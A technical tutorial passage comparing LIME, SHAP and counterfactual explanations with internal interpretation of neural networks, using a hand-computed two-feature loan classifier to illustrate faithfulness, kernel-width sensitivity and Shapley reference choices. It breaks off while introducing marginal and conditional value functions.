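# Explaining a neural classifier's decisions with LIME, SHAP and counterfactual examples, compared with interpreting its internal representations

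## What is being explained, and two ways to explain it

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. Its decisions depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes these as rules; a training procedure adjusts them on past examples until most of the program's answers are right. A person who reads the weights usually learns very little about why a particular application was refused. Research on explainability, or interpretability (the two terms overlap heavily), tries to explain such decisions.

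There are two broad ways to explain a neural classifier's decisions. A decision-level explanation accounts for one output of the trained classifier in terms of its input. The three dominant methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision; SHAP, which divides a score among the input features; and counterfactual examples, which are inputs close to the original that receive a different decision. Internal interpretation instead examines what the network's parts represent and how they produce the output.

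Both kinds of explanation require some knowledge of how the classifier is built. The classifier receives its input as features, which are numbers that describe the case, such as an applicant's income. A first layer of units computes weighted sums of these features, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The units between input and output are called "hidden" only because their values appear in neither, and a hidden layer's values for a given input are that input's hidden representation. The network then outputs a score, a number that expresses support for a class, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

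A model's score is easy to confuse with its decision, and most explanation methods work on the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) state in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the tests researchers apply to explanations also use only a real-valued score from the model, such as the probability of the predicted class. Explaining why a score is low therefore does not fully explain why the bank refused, since the refusal also depends on the bank's threshold.

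### A loan network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a bank describes each applicant by two numbers, an income score x1 and a repayment score x2. Both are 0 or more, and higher is better. These are inputs, despite their names; the network's own score is its output. The network has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

score = h1 − h2

The simple function mentioned above is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−4) = 0. The bank approves an application when the score is 3 or more.

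This network computes the smaller of the two inputs. Since x1 is never negative, h1 always equals x1. If income exceeds repayment, then h2 = x1 − x2, and the score is x1 − (x1 − x2) = x2. If income is at or below repayment, h2 is 0 and the score is x1.

| Applicant (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | refused |
| (2, 6) | 2 | 0 | 2 | refused |
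| (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 | approved |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | refused |

The decision to explain is the refusal of the applicant in the top row, who has a good income but a poor repayment record. The network's weights were set by hand rather than learned in training, but this makes no difference to the methods, because they all start from a finished network. The reader can check each explanation against the one short rule that the network follows, a full answer that nobody has for a real classifier.

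### One decision or the whole network, from outside or from inside

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one input, from global explanations, which concern the system as a whole and so cover every individual case. Its example of a local question is "Why did my loan get rejected?"

In the loan network, the score for (6, 2) and for applicants close by equals the repayment score, so small changes in income have no effect. For (2, 6) the score equals the income score, and small changes in repayment have no effect. Each local account is correct for its own applicant but wrong for the other. The global account is the rule "take the smaller". No single weighted sum of income and repayment reproduces that rule, because the score follows one input on one side of the line x1 = x2 and the other input on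 the other side. Mucsányi and colleagues argue more generally that explanation methods are attempts to replace a complicated model with something linear, and that this works tolerably for the full model in a small region of inputs, or for a few layers on inputs in general, but not for the full model on all inputs.

The methods also differ in how much access to the network they need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access also exposes all the internals, including the weights, hidden values and gradients (how fast the output changes as an input or weight changes), and allows further training of the model. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include some hidden values. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can all run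 on black-box access, but interpreting internal representations requires access to the network's internals.

A second network shows how much black-box access leaves out. Its hidden units are ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and its score is again the first minus the second. It also returns the smaller input, so the two networks give identical scores on every application that the bank could receive. But for (6, 2) its hidden values are 2 and 0, while those of the original are 6 and 4. A method that uses only outputs therefore cannot distinguish the networks by querying possible applications, even though correct descriptions of their hidden units must differ.

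The distinction between local and global explanations is independent of the distinction between outside and inside. A statement about the inside of the network can be local, such as "For this applicant the second hidden unit has the value 4", or global, such as "The second hidden unit measures how far income exceeds repayment". Some methods that explain a single decision in terms of its features also need more than black-box access, because they use the network's gradients.

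### Faithfulness

An explanation can be wrong about the classifier and still satisfy everybody who hears it. Suppose the bank tells the applicant (6, 2) that income and repayment together fell short. That sounds reasonable but is false, because the applicant (4, 4) gets the loan with the same total of 8.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use what are now the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of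 an explanation, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

The two terms also apply to accounts of a network's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns tools that put a language model's internal states into words. Its example is a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news. A reader may find that description highly plausible, but its faithfulness still has to be checked with a test it could fail.

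Jacovi and Goldberg further argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find inputs for which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how far an explanation holds, and for which inputs. "The score equals the repayment score" is right for every applicant whose income is at least as high as their repayment score and wrong for everyone else. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a practical test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone told that the low repayment score caused the refusal of (6, 2) will correctly predict that (6, 4) succeeds, while someone told that the total caused it will wrongly expect (5, 3), which has the same total, to fail.

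There are two difficulties with all this, and they recur whenever somebody claims to have measured faithfulness. One is that the definitions do not quite agree about what an explanation must match. For Jacovi and Goldberg it is the reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. The pair of loan networks shows the gap, since they share all of their behaviour and differ in their intermediate steps. Jacovi and Goldberg in fact found, underneath many existing tests, an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, and they left its merits open. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for the two loan networks is unfaithful. For a decision-level method this seems a fair demand. For internal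 interpretation it would punish a correct answer. (One could reply that both networks do the same thing, namely take one input and subtract its excess over the other. At that level of description they do. At the level of which unit carries which quantity they do not, and that is the level at which most internal work operates.)

The other difficulty is that an explanation often leaves unclear what it claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is for this reason "incompletely specified". An explanation that singles out a feature may mean that the output depends on that feature, or that the feature is enough to produce the output. Suppose the explanation for refusing applicant (2, 2) is "the repayment score was the reason". A repayment score of 2 is enough for a refusal, whatever the income. But a better repayment score would not have helped, because raising it to 6 while income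 stays at 2 leaves the overall score at 2. The explanation is therefore faithful only on the second reading. For (6, 2) the two readings agree, which is part of what makes that applicant a convenient place to start. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three widely used measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose.

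### What people ask about a refusal

The applicant will probably ask why. Mucsányi and colleagues, drawing on work in the social sciences, note that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of some unstated alternative. "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "when you approved my neighbour" or "when I qualified last year". The right answer can differ, so it helps to split the question up.

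*Which features drove the decision?* An attribution answers this with a list that gives, for each feature, a number for how much it contributed to the score. LIME and SHAP both produce such lists. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) places importance statistics of this kind among explanations that identify the attributes behind a decision without describing how the model used them. From one number for income and one for repayment, the applicant can learn that repayment weighed against them, but not that the network takes the smaller of the two features.

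A counterfactual example shows what would change the bank's decision by giving a changed application that the bank would approve. An attribution does not show this, because an applicant who knows that repayment counted heavily still doesn't know how far it has to rise. Applicants usually want a change that they can actually make, which researchers call recourse.

Auditors and developers ask more often than applicants do whether the model relies on something it should not, and neither kind of explanation settles this alone. If the suspect attribute is an input, a decision-level method can vary it and record what happens to the score. If it is not, a large network may still reconstruct it from other inputs, for example a person's ethnicity from their address and purchases, and then there is no single feature to vary. An internal method can look for the attribute in the hidden representation.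 This is worth doing because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while biases remain in its underlying reasoning. However, finding the attribute with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the hidden values, establishes a correlation and not that the network uses the attribute, as Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

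Only internal interpretation addresses what the network computes inside. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a behavioural description, which summarises how outputs vary with inputs, with a mechanistic explanation, which names the intermediate variables that produce the outputs. The paper requires a mechanistic explanation to predict what happens on new examples and to be testable by intervening on the network. "The second hidden unit measures how far income exceeds repayment" is a candidate. It implies that the unit will take the value 7 for an applicant with income 9 and repayment 2, which anyone with access to the hidden values can check.

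The applicant has little use for that last answer, and an engineer who must decide whether the network will behave sensibly for next year's applicants may have little use for the first. Much of the disagreement over which kind of explanation is better arises because people are asking different questions.

### The trouble with "post-hoc"

Some of the disagreement is about the term "post-hoc". Many authors apply it to LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't distinguish them from internal methods, and readers who assume it does will misread much of the literature.

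*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) did much to popularise the term. Lipton found that researchers who claimed their models were interpretable meant quite different things by it, and he grouped these meanings into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" A model may be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because the behaviour of its training algorithm is well understood. Post-hoc explanation concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?" and may not reveal how the model works. The loan network meets the first two criteria for transparency even though it is neural, which fits Lipton's remark that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

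Lipton's post-hoc category included methods that look inside a model as well as methods that explain it from the outside. Along with LIME and verbal explanations, it covered visualizations of learned representations, including a technique that alters an image to excite chosen hidden units and so shows what they respond to. He also warned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation was not absolute. Later summaries drew it more sharply. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes transparency as how a model functions internally and post-hoc interpretation as how it behaves. On that wording, any method that looks inside a model seems to belong with transparency.

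Recent authors disagree about whether interpreting a model's internals counts as post-hoc explanation. Gao and colleagues contrast post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable by design, so their post-hoc group covers anything done to a finished model. It includes LIME and SHAP at a "behavioral" level, and probes and sparse autoencoders at an "internal" level. Sparse autoencoders rewrite hidden values as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also groups probes with LIME. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) instead distinguish models interpretable by design, post-hoc explanation, and mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean reverse-engineering what a network has learned. They still class displaying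 attention weights as post-hoc, even though these are internal numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word. They reserve the mechanistic label for work that intervenes, for instance by switching a component off. Sheh and Monteath drew a different contrast in 2018, between "post-hoc rationalisation", which reconstructs reasons from outside, and "introspective" explanation, which takes them from the process that produced the decision.

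Gao and colleagues count switching off network components as a post-hoc method, while Kadem and Zheng do not. A warning that post-hoc explanations are only approximations therefore applies to this method only if the warning uses the term as Gao and colleagues do. Literally, "post-hoc" just means "after training", and in that sense decision-level explanation and internal interpretation are both post-hoc. Decision-level explanation describes one output in terms of its input, whereas internal interpretation describes the hidden units and directions between them.

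## Fitting a simple model around one decision

A weighted sum of income and repayment may come close to the loan network's rule for one applicant and others like them, even though no weighted sum reproduces the rule for every applicant. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses this idea. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and demonstrated it on text and photographs.

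### The algorithm

LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can read. For a text these are words. For a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels.
2. Make N copies of the input and switch off a random selection of units in each. A switched-off word disappears from the text, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
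4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K units to the recorded outputs, letting the close copies count most.

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) of an input x solves a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model to explain, and f(z) is its output for one class, usually a probability. Each copy has two descriptions: z is the altered input that goes into the model, and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which units are on. The surrogate g receives only z′. G is the family of permitted surrogates, in this case the weighted sums g(z′) = w0 + w1z1′ + w2z2′ + …, with one weight per unit. (The paper's formula omits the constant w0. The example below includes it, as regressions usually do.)

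L is the sum of the squared differences between model and surrogate over all N copies, each multiplied by the exponential kernel πx(z). The kernel equals 1 for the original input and shrinks towards 0 as the distance D from the original grows. The kernel width σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(g), the complexity penalty, is 0 if g has at most K nonzero weights and infinite otherwise.

Finding the best K units exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and a heavy enough penalty forces them all to exactly 0. As the penalty decreases, units gain nonzero weights one after another. K-Lasso uses this sequence to pick K units, then refits them by weighted least squares without the penalty, because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected units.

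### The refused applicant, worked by hand

The applicant (6, 2) is already described by two readable units, income and repayment, so there is no need to select features with K-Lasso. A bank can't delete an applicant's income the way one deletes a word, so "off" still needs a definition. Suppose it means "replaced by 1", a poor score. LIME then compares the applicant with the input (1, 1), called the reference input. Two units allow only four combinations, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling.

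If D is the Euclidean distance between the lists of 1s and 0s, D² is the number of switched-off features. Each one multiplies a copy's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²), which rises from near 0 for a narrow kernel to near 1 for a wide one.

| Income | Repayment | Input to the network | Score | Weight of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | (6, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| on | off | (6, 1) | 1 | q |
| off | on | (1, 2) | 1 | q |
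| off | off | (1, 1) | 1 | q² |

The two features affect the scores in the same way, so their fitted weights must be equal. Let the surrogate's error (score minus fitted value) be a on the original, b on each copy with one feature off, and c on the copy with both off. At the minimum, a + qb = 0 and b + qc = 0. The scores are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so a − 2b + c = 1 whatever the fitted weights. Solving these equations gives c = 1/(1+q)² and b = −q/(1+q)², so each feature's weight is c − b = 1/(1+q).

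With q = 1, all copies count equally and both weights are 0.5. With q = 0.25, both weights are 0.8, and they approach 1 as q approaches 0. The network, the applicant and the four scores stay the same, so the explanation changes only because the width of the neighbourhood does.

LIME gives income as much weight as repayment at every kernel width, even though a small change in this applicant's income wouldn't affect the result. LIME only varies income by switching it off, which lowers it from 6 to 1. That is below the repayment score, so income then determines the result. A narrower kernel doesn't help, because it only reduces the weight of distant copies, and no copy with a different income is closer than (1, 2).

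Both weights are also positive, which may look odd in the explanation of a refusal. They are positive because each of the applicant's values gives a higher score than a value of 1 would. If "off" instead means "replaced by 3", the four scores, in the order of the table, become 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the surrogate fits them perfectly at any width, with a weight of 0 for income and −1 for repayment. This explanation is much more useful to the applicant, although only the reference input has changed. If LIME had used the decision instead of the score, with "off" again meaning 1, all four copies would have been refusals and both weights would have been 0.

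### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model really uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test favoured LIME because the models took the presence of words as their input, which is also how LIME represents text. It also measured only recall, which is the share of those words that appeared in the explanation, and not whether their weights were right. On the loan network, LIME would have perfect recall because it names both features, but it would still mislead the applicant about income.

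The other experiments tested whether explanations help people judge a whole classifier. To do that, a person has to read several explanations, which are selected by a procedure called submodular pick. A feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all explanations, and a selection's coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once. The procedure keeps adding the explanation that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number the person is willing to read. An explanation that resembles one already selected adds little coverage. "Submodular" is the mathematical term for such diminishing returns, which guarantee that this greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

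Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion then compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts and relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The other was trained on data with many of these accidental clues removed. The original classifier scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test set and the cleaned one 88.6%, so test accuracy alone would have favored the original. On new web pages about the same subjects, however, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. The workers saw six posts, each with six words marked as the explanation, and most picked the cleaned classifier. They did best with LIME and submodular pick, but they also did well with a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, so the benefit was not unique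 to LIME.

In another test, workers used the explanations to improve the original classifier by removing words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds took about eleven minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

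| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the sample was small and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The flaw also suited the method, because snow fills patches of an image and LIME works by switching patches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the method would not suit a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no selection of patches can represent that reason.

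### Units, "off" values and targets

LIME's objective leaves several choices to the user, including what the units are and what it means to switch them off. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) examined a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid all but the most important patch by filling each hidden patch with its average colour, as LIME's released software does, the probability was still 77%, possibly because average colours leave the outlines of objects visible. When they painted the hidden area black instead, the leading answers became Siberian husky (59%) and chihuahua (17%).

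The same photograph shows that a weighted sum cannot represent overlap between separate contributions. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3, but uncovering the second after the first raised the probability by only four percentage points, to 81%, because the patches were neighbours and carried much the same information.

For tables, LIME by default divides each feature's range into four brackets with equal shares of the data, and treats the feature as "on" when a copy falls into the same bracket as the original (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). A weight for income therefore describes the effect of being in the applicant's income bracket, not the effect of a one-unit increase in income.

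The explanation also depends on what the regression fits. LIME normally fits the probability of a class, but one can also fit the logit, the logarithm of the odds. Many networks add up evidence on this scale before converting it into a probability. Suppose that switching off a word lowers the logit by 5. If the logit falls from 2.5 to −2.5, the probability drops from 0.92 to 0.08. If it falls from 10 to 5, the probability drops by less than 0.01, and LIME will give the word almost no weight when fitting probabilities. A related problem arises with overconfident models, whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Sokol and Flach note that the explanation for any class but the top one can then become very sensitive to which copies LIME draws.

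Each class also needs its own surrogate. The same patch can therefore have a large weight for both "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", and the two explanations don't show why the model scored one class higher than the other.

### Different runs, different explanations

Two features have few enough combinations to query them all, but twenty patches have more than a million, so LIME queries only a random sample. A second run on the same input can therefore give a different explanation.

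Repeated runs of LIME differ more in some cases than in others. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 50 times on a model that imitated COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The leading features, including race and age, varied little between runs. But on artificial data with eight features, 100 runs on the same input could select different features.

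LIME's explanations of images can change considerably with the random seed. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained a network's predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 most important patches between runs. With more than 2,000 perturbed copies per explanation and LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, the average Jaccard index (patches in both lists divided by patches in either) was only about 0.4, equivalent to two lists of 20 sharing about 11 patches.

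Tan and colleagues trace this to the kernel. With a width of 0.25, switching off one patch multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−16), roughly one ten-millionth. Most randomly drawn copies have about half their patches off, and with 20 patches, a copy with half of them off gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy with at most one patch off occurs about twice in 100,000 draws, so a run of 2,000 will usually contain none. LIME's software also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. When the copies have almost no weight, this penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the whole explanation towards zero, leaving largely noise. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it accounts for, was also close to zero.

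As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose drawing copies close to the original input more often, instead of drawing copies at random and then giving nearly all of them very little weight. Both methods approach the same solution as the number of copies grows, and the proposed one gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

Their diagnosis depends on the distance measure, however. Sokol and Flach use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and take the square root of the kernel, as the released software does. On that measure, a copy with 10 of 20 patches off keeps a weight of about 0.5. The same width of 0.25 is extremely narrow under one distance and quite generous under the other, so readers can't judge how local an explanation is from the width alone.

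LIME settings still vary widely in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 copies per explanation and a width of 0.1. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, uses 5,000 copies. It also repeats each explanation ten times with new seeds and reports the surrogate's R². Both checks take little enough computation to be routine. Repeating the explanation tests whether it is stable, while R² measures how well the surrogate fits the classifier. In the loan example, every run would agree because the procedure involves no randomness, yet with q = 1 the surrogate is off by 0.25 on all four copies.

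### Kernel width and the limits of better sampling

More samples reduce the noise but don't show which width to use. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's weights converge to when the model is a weighted sum and the data are tabular. Each weight is proportional to the feature's actual effect in the model, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight near 0. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width.

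Their example is the model f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2 with eight further features that it ignores. At a width of 1, LIME's weights for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, x2's weight disappeared but x1's did not. For a model of this kind, a feature's weight depends on the difference between its average value inside the original's bracket and its average value outside, with closer copies counting more. At certain widths, the copies above and below the bracket cancel out, so the weight is zero and LIME omits a feature that the model uses. If the width is much too small, nearly all the copies that count lie in the same brackets as the original, and the surrogate becomes a constant.

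There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider kernel makes repeated runs more consistent but makes the surrogate fit the model less well. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. According to *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), explanations from narrow and wide kernels differ most for inputs near the boundary between two classes, such as applicants who only just miss a loan. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the software's default width for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For the loan network this is about 1.06, which makes both weights 0.71 with the kernel in the 2016 paper and 0.61 with that kernel's square root.

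In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list nearly fifty variants of LIME, which try to fix its problems by changing the units, the sampling, the kernel or the surrogate. They found no available code for half of the work they surveyed, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which is best. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and the difficulty of tuning the neighbourhood among LIME's weaknesses.

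Some errors would remain even with unlimited samples. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses one pair of features when a separate feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. A good local explanation should give no weight to the pair the model does not use for the input being explained. They report that LIME does not reliably do this. The problem can also arise in neural networks built from ReLU units, because they compute a different weighted sum in each region of their inputs. In the loan network, the line x1 = x2 separates two such regions, and income got its weight because the copy (1, 2) lies across that line from the applicant.

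Drawing copies closer to the input can reduce this kind of error. In the artificial data of Zhang and colleagues, different features mattered in different regions, and LIME often picked the features that divided the regions instead of those that mattered within them. For one input, they narrowed the sampling itself by a factor of ten, and LIME then recovered the three features that mattered there. For the loan applicant, copies such as (5.9, 2) and (6, 1.9) would give income a weight of 0. But copies that close show only the effect of tiny changes, so they would not show that income matters once it falls below 2. The version of SHAP that Tan and colleagues describe keeps LIME's regression on switched-off features but replaces the exponential kernel with one that has no width to choose.

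## Dividing a score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, avoided having to choose a kernel width by first listing conditions that a division of the score among the features should meet, then looking for the division that meets them. The result, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), applies a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members.

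### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a value function v. For any subset S of the players (a coalition), v(S) is the payoff that S could earn without the others. The problem is how to divide the whole group's payoff among the players. Serrano (2007) counts the Shapley value among the field's most central solutions in *Cooperative Games*.

Lundberg and Lee used a small game of this kind in a user study. Three men answer quiz questions, and the group wins $1 for each correct answer its best member gives. A gets five right, B gets four and C gets none, so they win $5. Paying A all of it would ignore that B could have won $4 without him. Shapley's solution is to imagine the men arriving one at a time, credit each with the amount his arrival adds to the winnings, and average over all possible orders. C never adds anything. If A arrives before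 B, A adds $5 and B adds nothing. If B arrives before A, B adds $4 and A adds $1. On average, A gets $3, B gets $2 and C gets nothing.

For n players, the credit φi of player i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

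The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these four axioms. The credits add up to the total payoff (efficiency). Players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's credit in the combined game is the sum of their credits in the two games (additivity). Additivity is the least obvious axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the sum of two games has no very natural meaning, and that game theorists have described the axiom as mathematically convenient.

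### The SHAP theorem

SHAP treats the features as players and the model's score as the payoff, so v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. Its explanation is a weighted sum, like LIME's surrogate, in which the constant φ0 is the score with no features known and the weights are the features' credits. Lundberg and Lee require these credits to have three properties.

Local accuracy means that φ0 plus all the credits equals the model's score for the input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input, such as a word the text doesn't contain, gets a credit of 0. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to the score in a new model as in the old one, whatever other features are known, its credit must not go down. For example, if the bank retrains its network so that a good repayment record helps every applicant more than before, a consistent explanation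 method won't lower the credit for repayment.

According to their theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties, so any other additive explanation must violate local accuracy or consistency. For example, LIME's explanation of the applicant (6, 2) violates local accuracy. With "off" meaning 1 and all copies weighted equally, its constant and weights add up to 1.75, while the network's score is 2.

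The proof has a gap. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) required symmetry, but the 2017 paper dropped it as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample using a model that multiplies three features, each of which equals 1 for the explained input and almost always 0 elsewhere. A method that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3, instead of averaging over all orders, gives practically all the credit to feature 3, whereas the Shapley values are one third each. Yet this method also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The uniqueness result holds if symmetry is required as well.

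Lundberg and Lee also checked whether people find the division natural. They asked online workers to divide the quiz winnings, and to divide a "sickness score" between fever and cough. The score was 5 with either symptom alone but only 2 with both, so each symptom gets a Shapley credit of 1 when a patient has both. The workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with its competitors. This is evidence that SHAP is plausible on two problems simple enough to solve in one's head, but it doesn't show that SHAP is faithful to a large network.

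### Three reference inputs for one applicant

A game defines the payoff of every smaller coalition, but the user of a classifier has to define it by choosing what replaces the absent features, as with LIME's "off" values. The theorem applies only after that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of possible choices makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

The simplest choice is to replace absent features with the values of one reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi call this method Baseline Shapley. For the applicant (6, 2), with (4, 4) as the reference, the network needs to score four inputs:

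| Known features | Input to the network | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (4, 4) | 4 |
| income | (6, 4) | 4 |
| repayment | (4, 2) | 2 |
| both | (6, 2) | 2 |

Adding income first changes the score by 0, and adding repayment afterwards changes it by −2. In the opposite order, repayment again contributes −2 and income 0. The credits are therefore 0 for income and −2 for repayment. The same procedure with two other references gives quite different results:

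| Reference input | Its score | Credit for income | Credit for repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, and in each the reference's score plus the credits comes to 2. The rows differ because each compares the refused applicant with a different reference. The applicant scores 2 points less than (4, 4), whom the bank approved, only because of a poorer repayment record; the higher income makes no difference. Compared with (1, 1), the applicant is better on both features and scores 1 point more, but neither improvement would have raised the score without the other, so the two share the credit. The reference (1, 2) has the same repayment score as the applicant, so only income can explain the difference in their scores.

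Kumar and colleagues describe credits of this kind as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is the reference. An explanation of why the bank rejected an applicant should therefore use an accepted applicant as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the reference can match the rejected applicant on features that the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get no credit, and the explanation focuses on the rest.

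References chosen for convenience are riskier. A row of zeros is a common choice, and for (6, 2) it gives credits of 1 and 1. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that zero may be an arbitrary point on a feature's scale. In that case, the credits are partly arbitrary too. The same paper shows that using an average person as the reference gives height and weight no credit for anyone of average height and weight, which is easier to interpret.

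### Averaging over many references

Often no single reference is the obvious choice, so SHAP users supply a background data set and average over it. Suppose the bank's background data are the three references above, each counted once. Their average score is 2, the same as the applicant's. Averaging the three rows gives income a credit of 0.5 and repayment a credit of −0.5.

The credits correctly explain why this applicant scores 2 rather than the average, but nobody in the background data scores 2. Kumar and colleagues object more generally that the average may be an outcome no real case has, which makes it a strange thing to compare anyone with. Averaging also hides that the −0.5 for repayment is the average of −2, 0.5 and 0. The comparison with (4, 4) is much more informative for the refused applicant.

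With a whole distribution of references, a further choice appears. When some features are known, should the replacements for the others come from the overall distribution, or only from cases that resemble the applicant on the known features? In symbols, with R for the features outside S and capital X for values drawn from the data:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xS, XR) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ]

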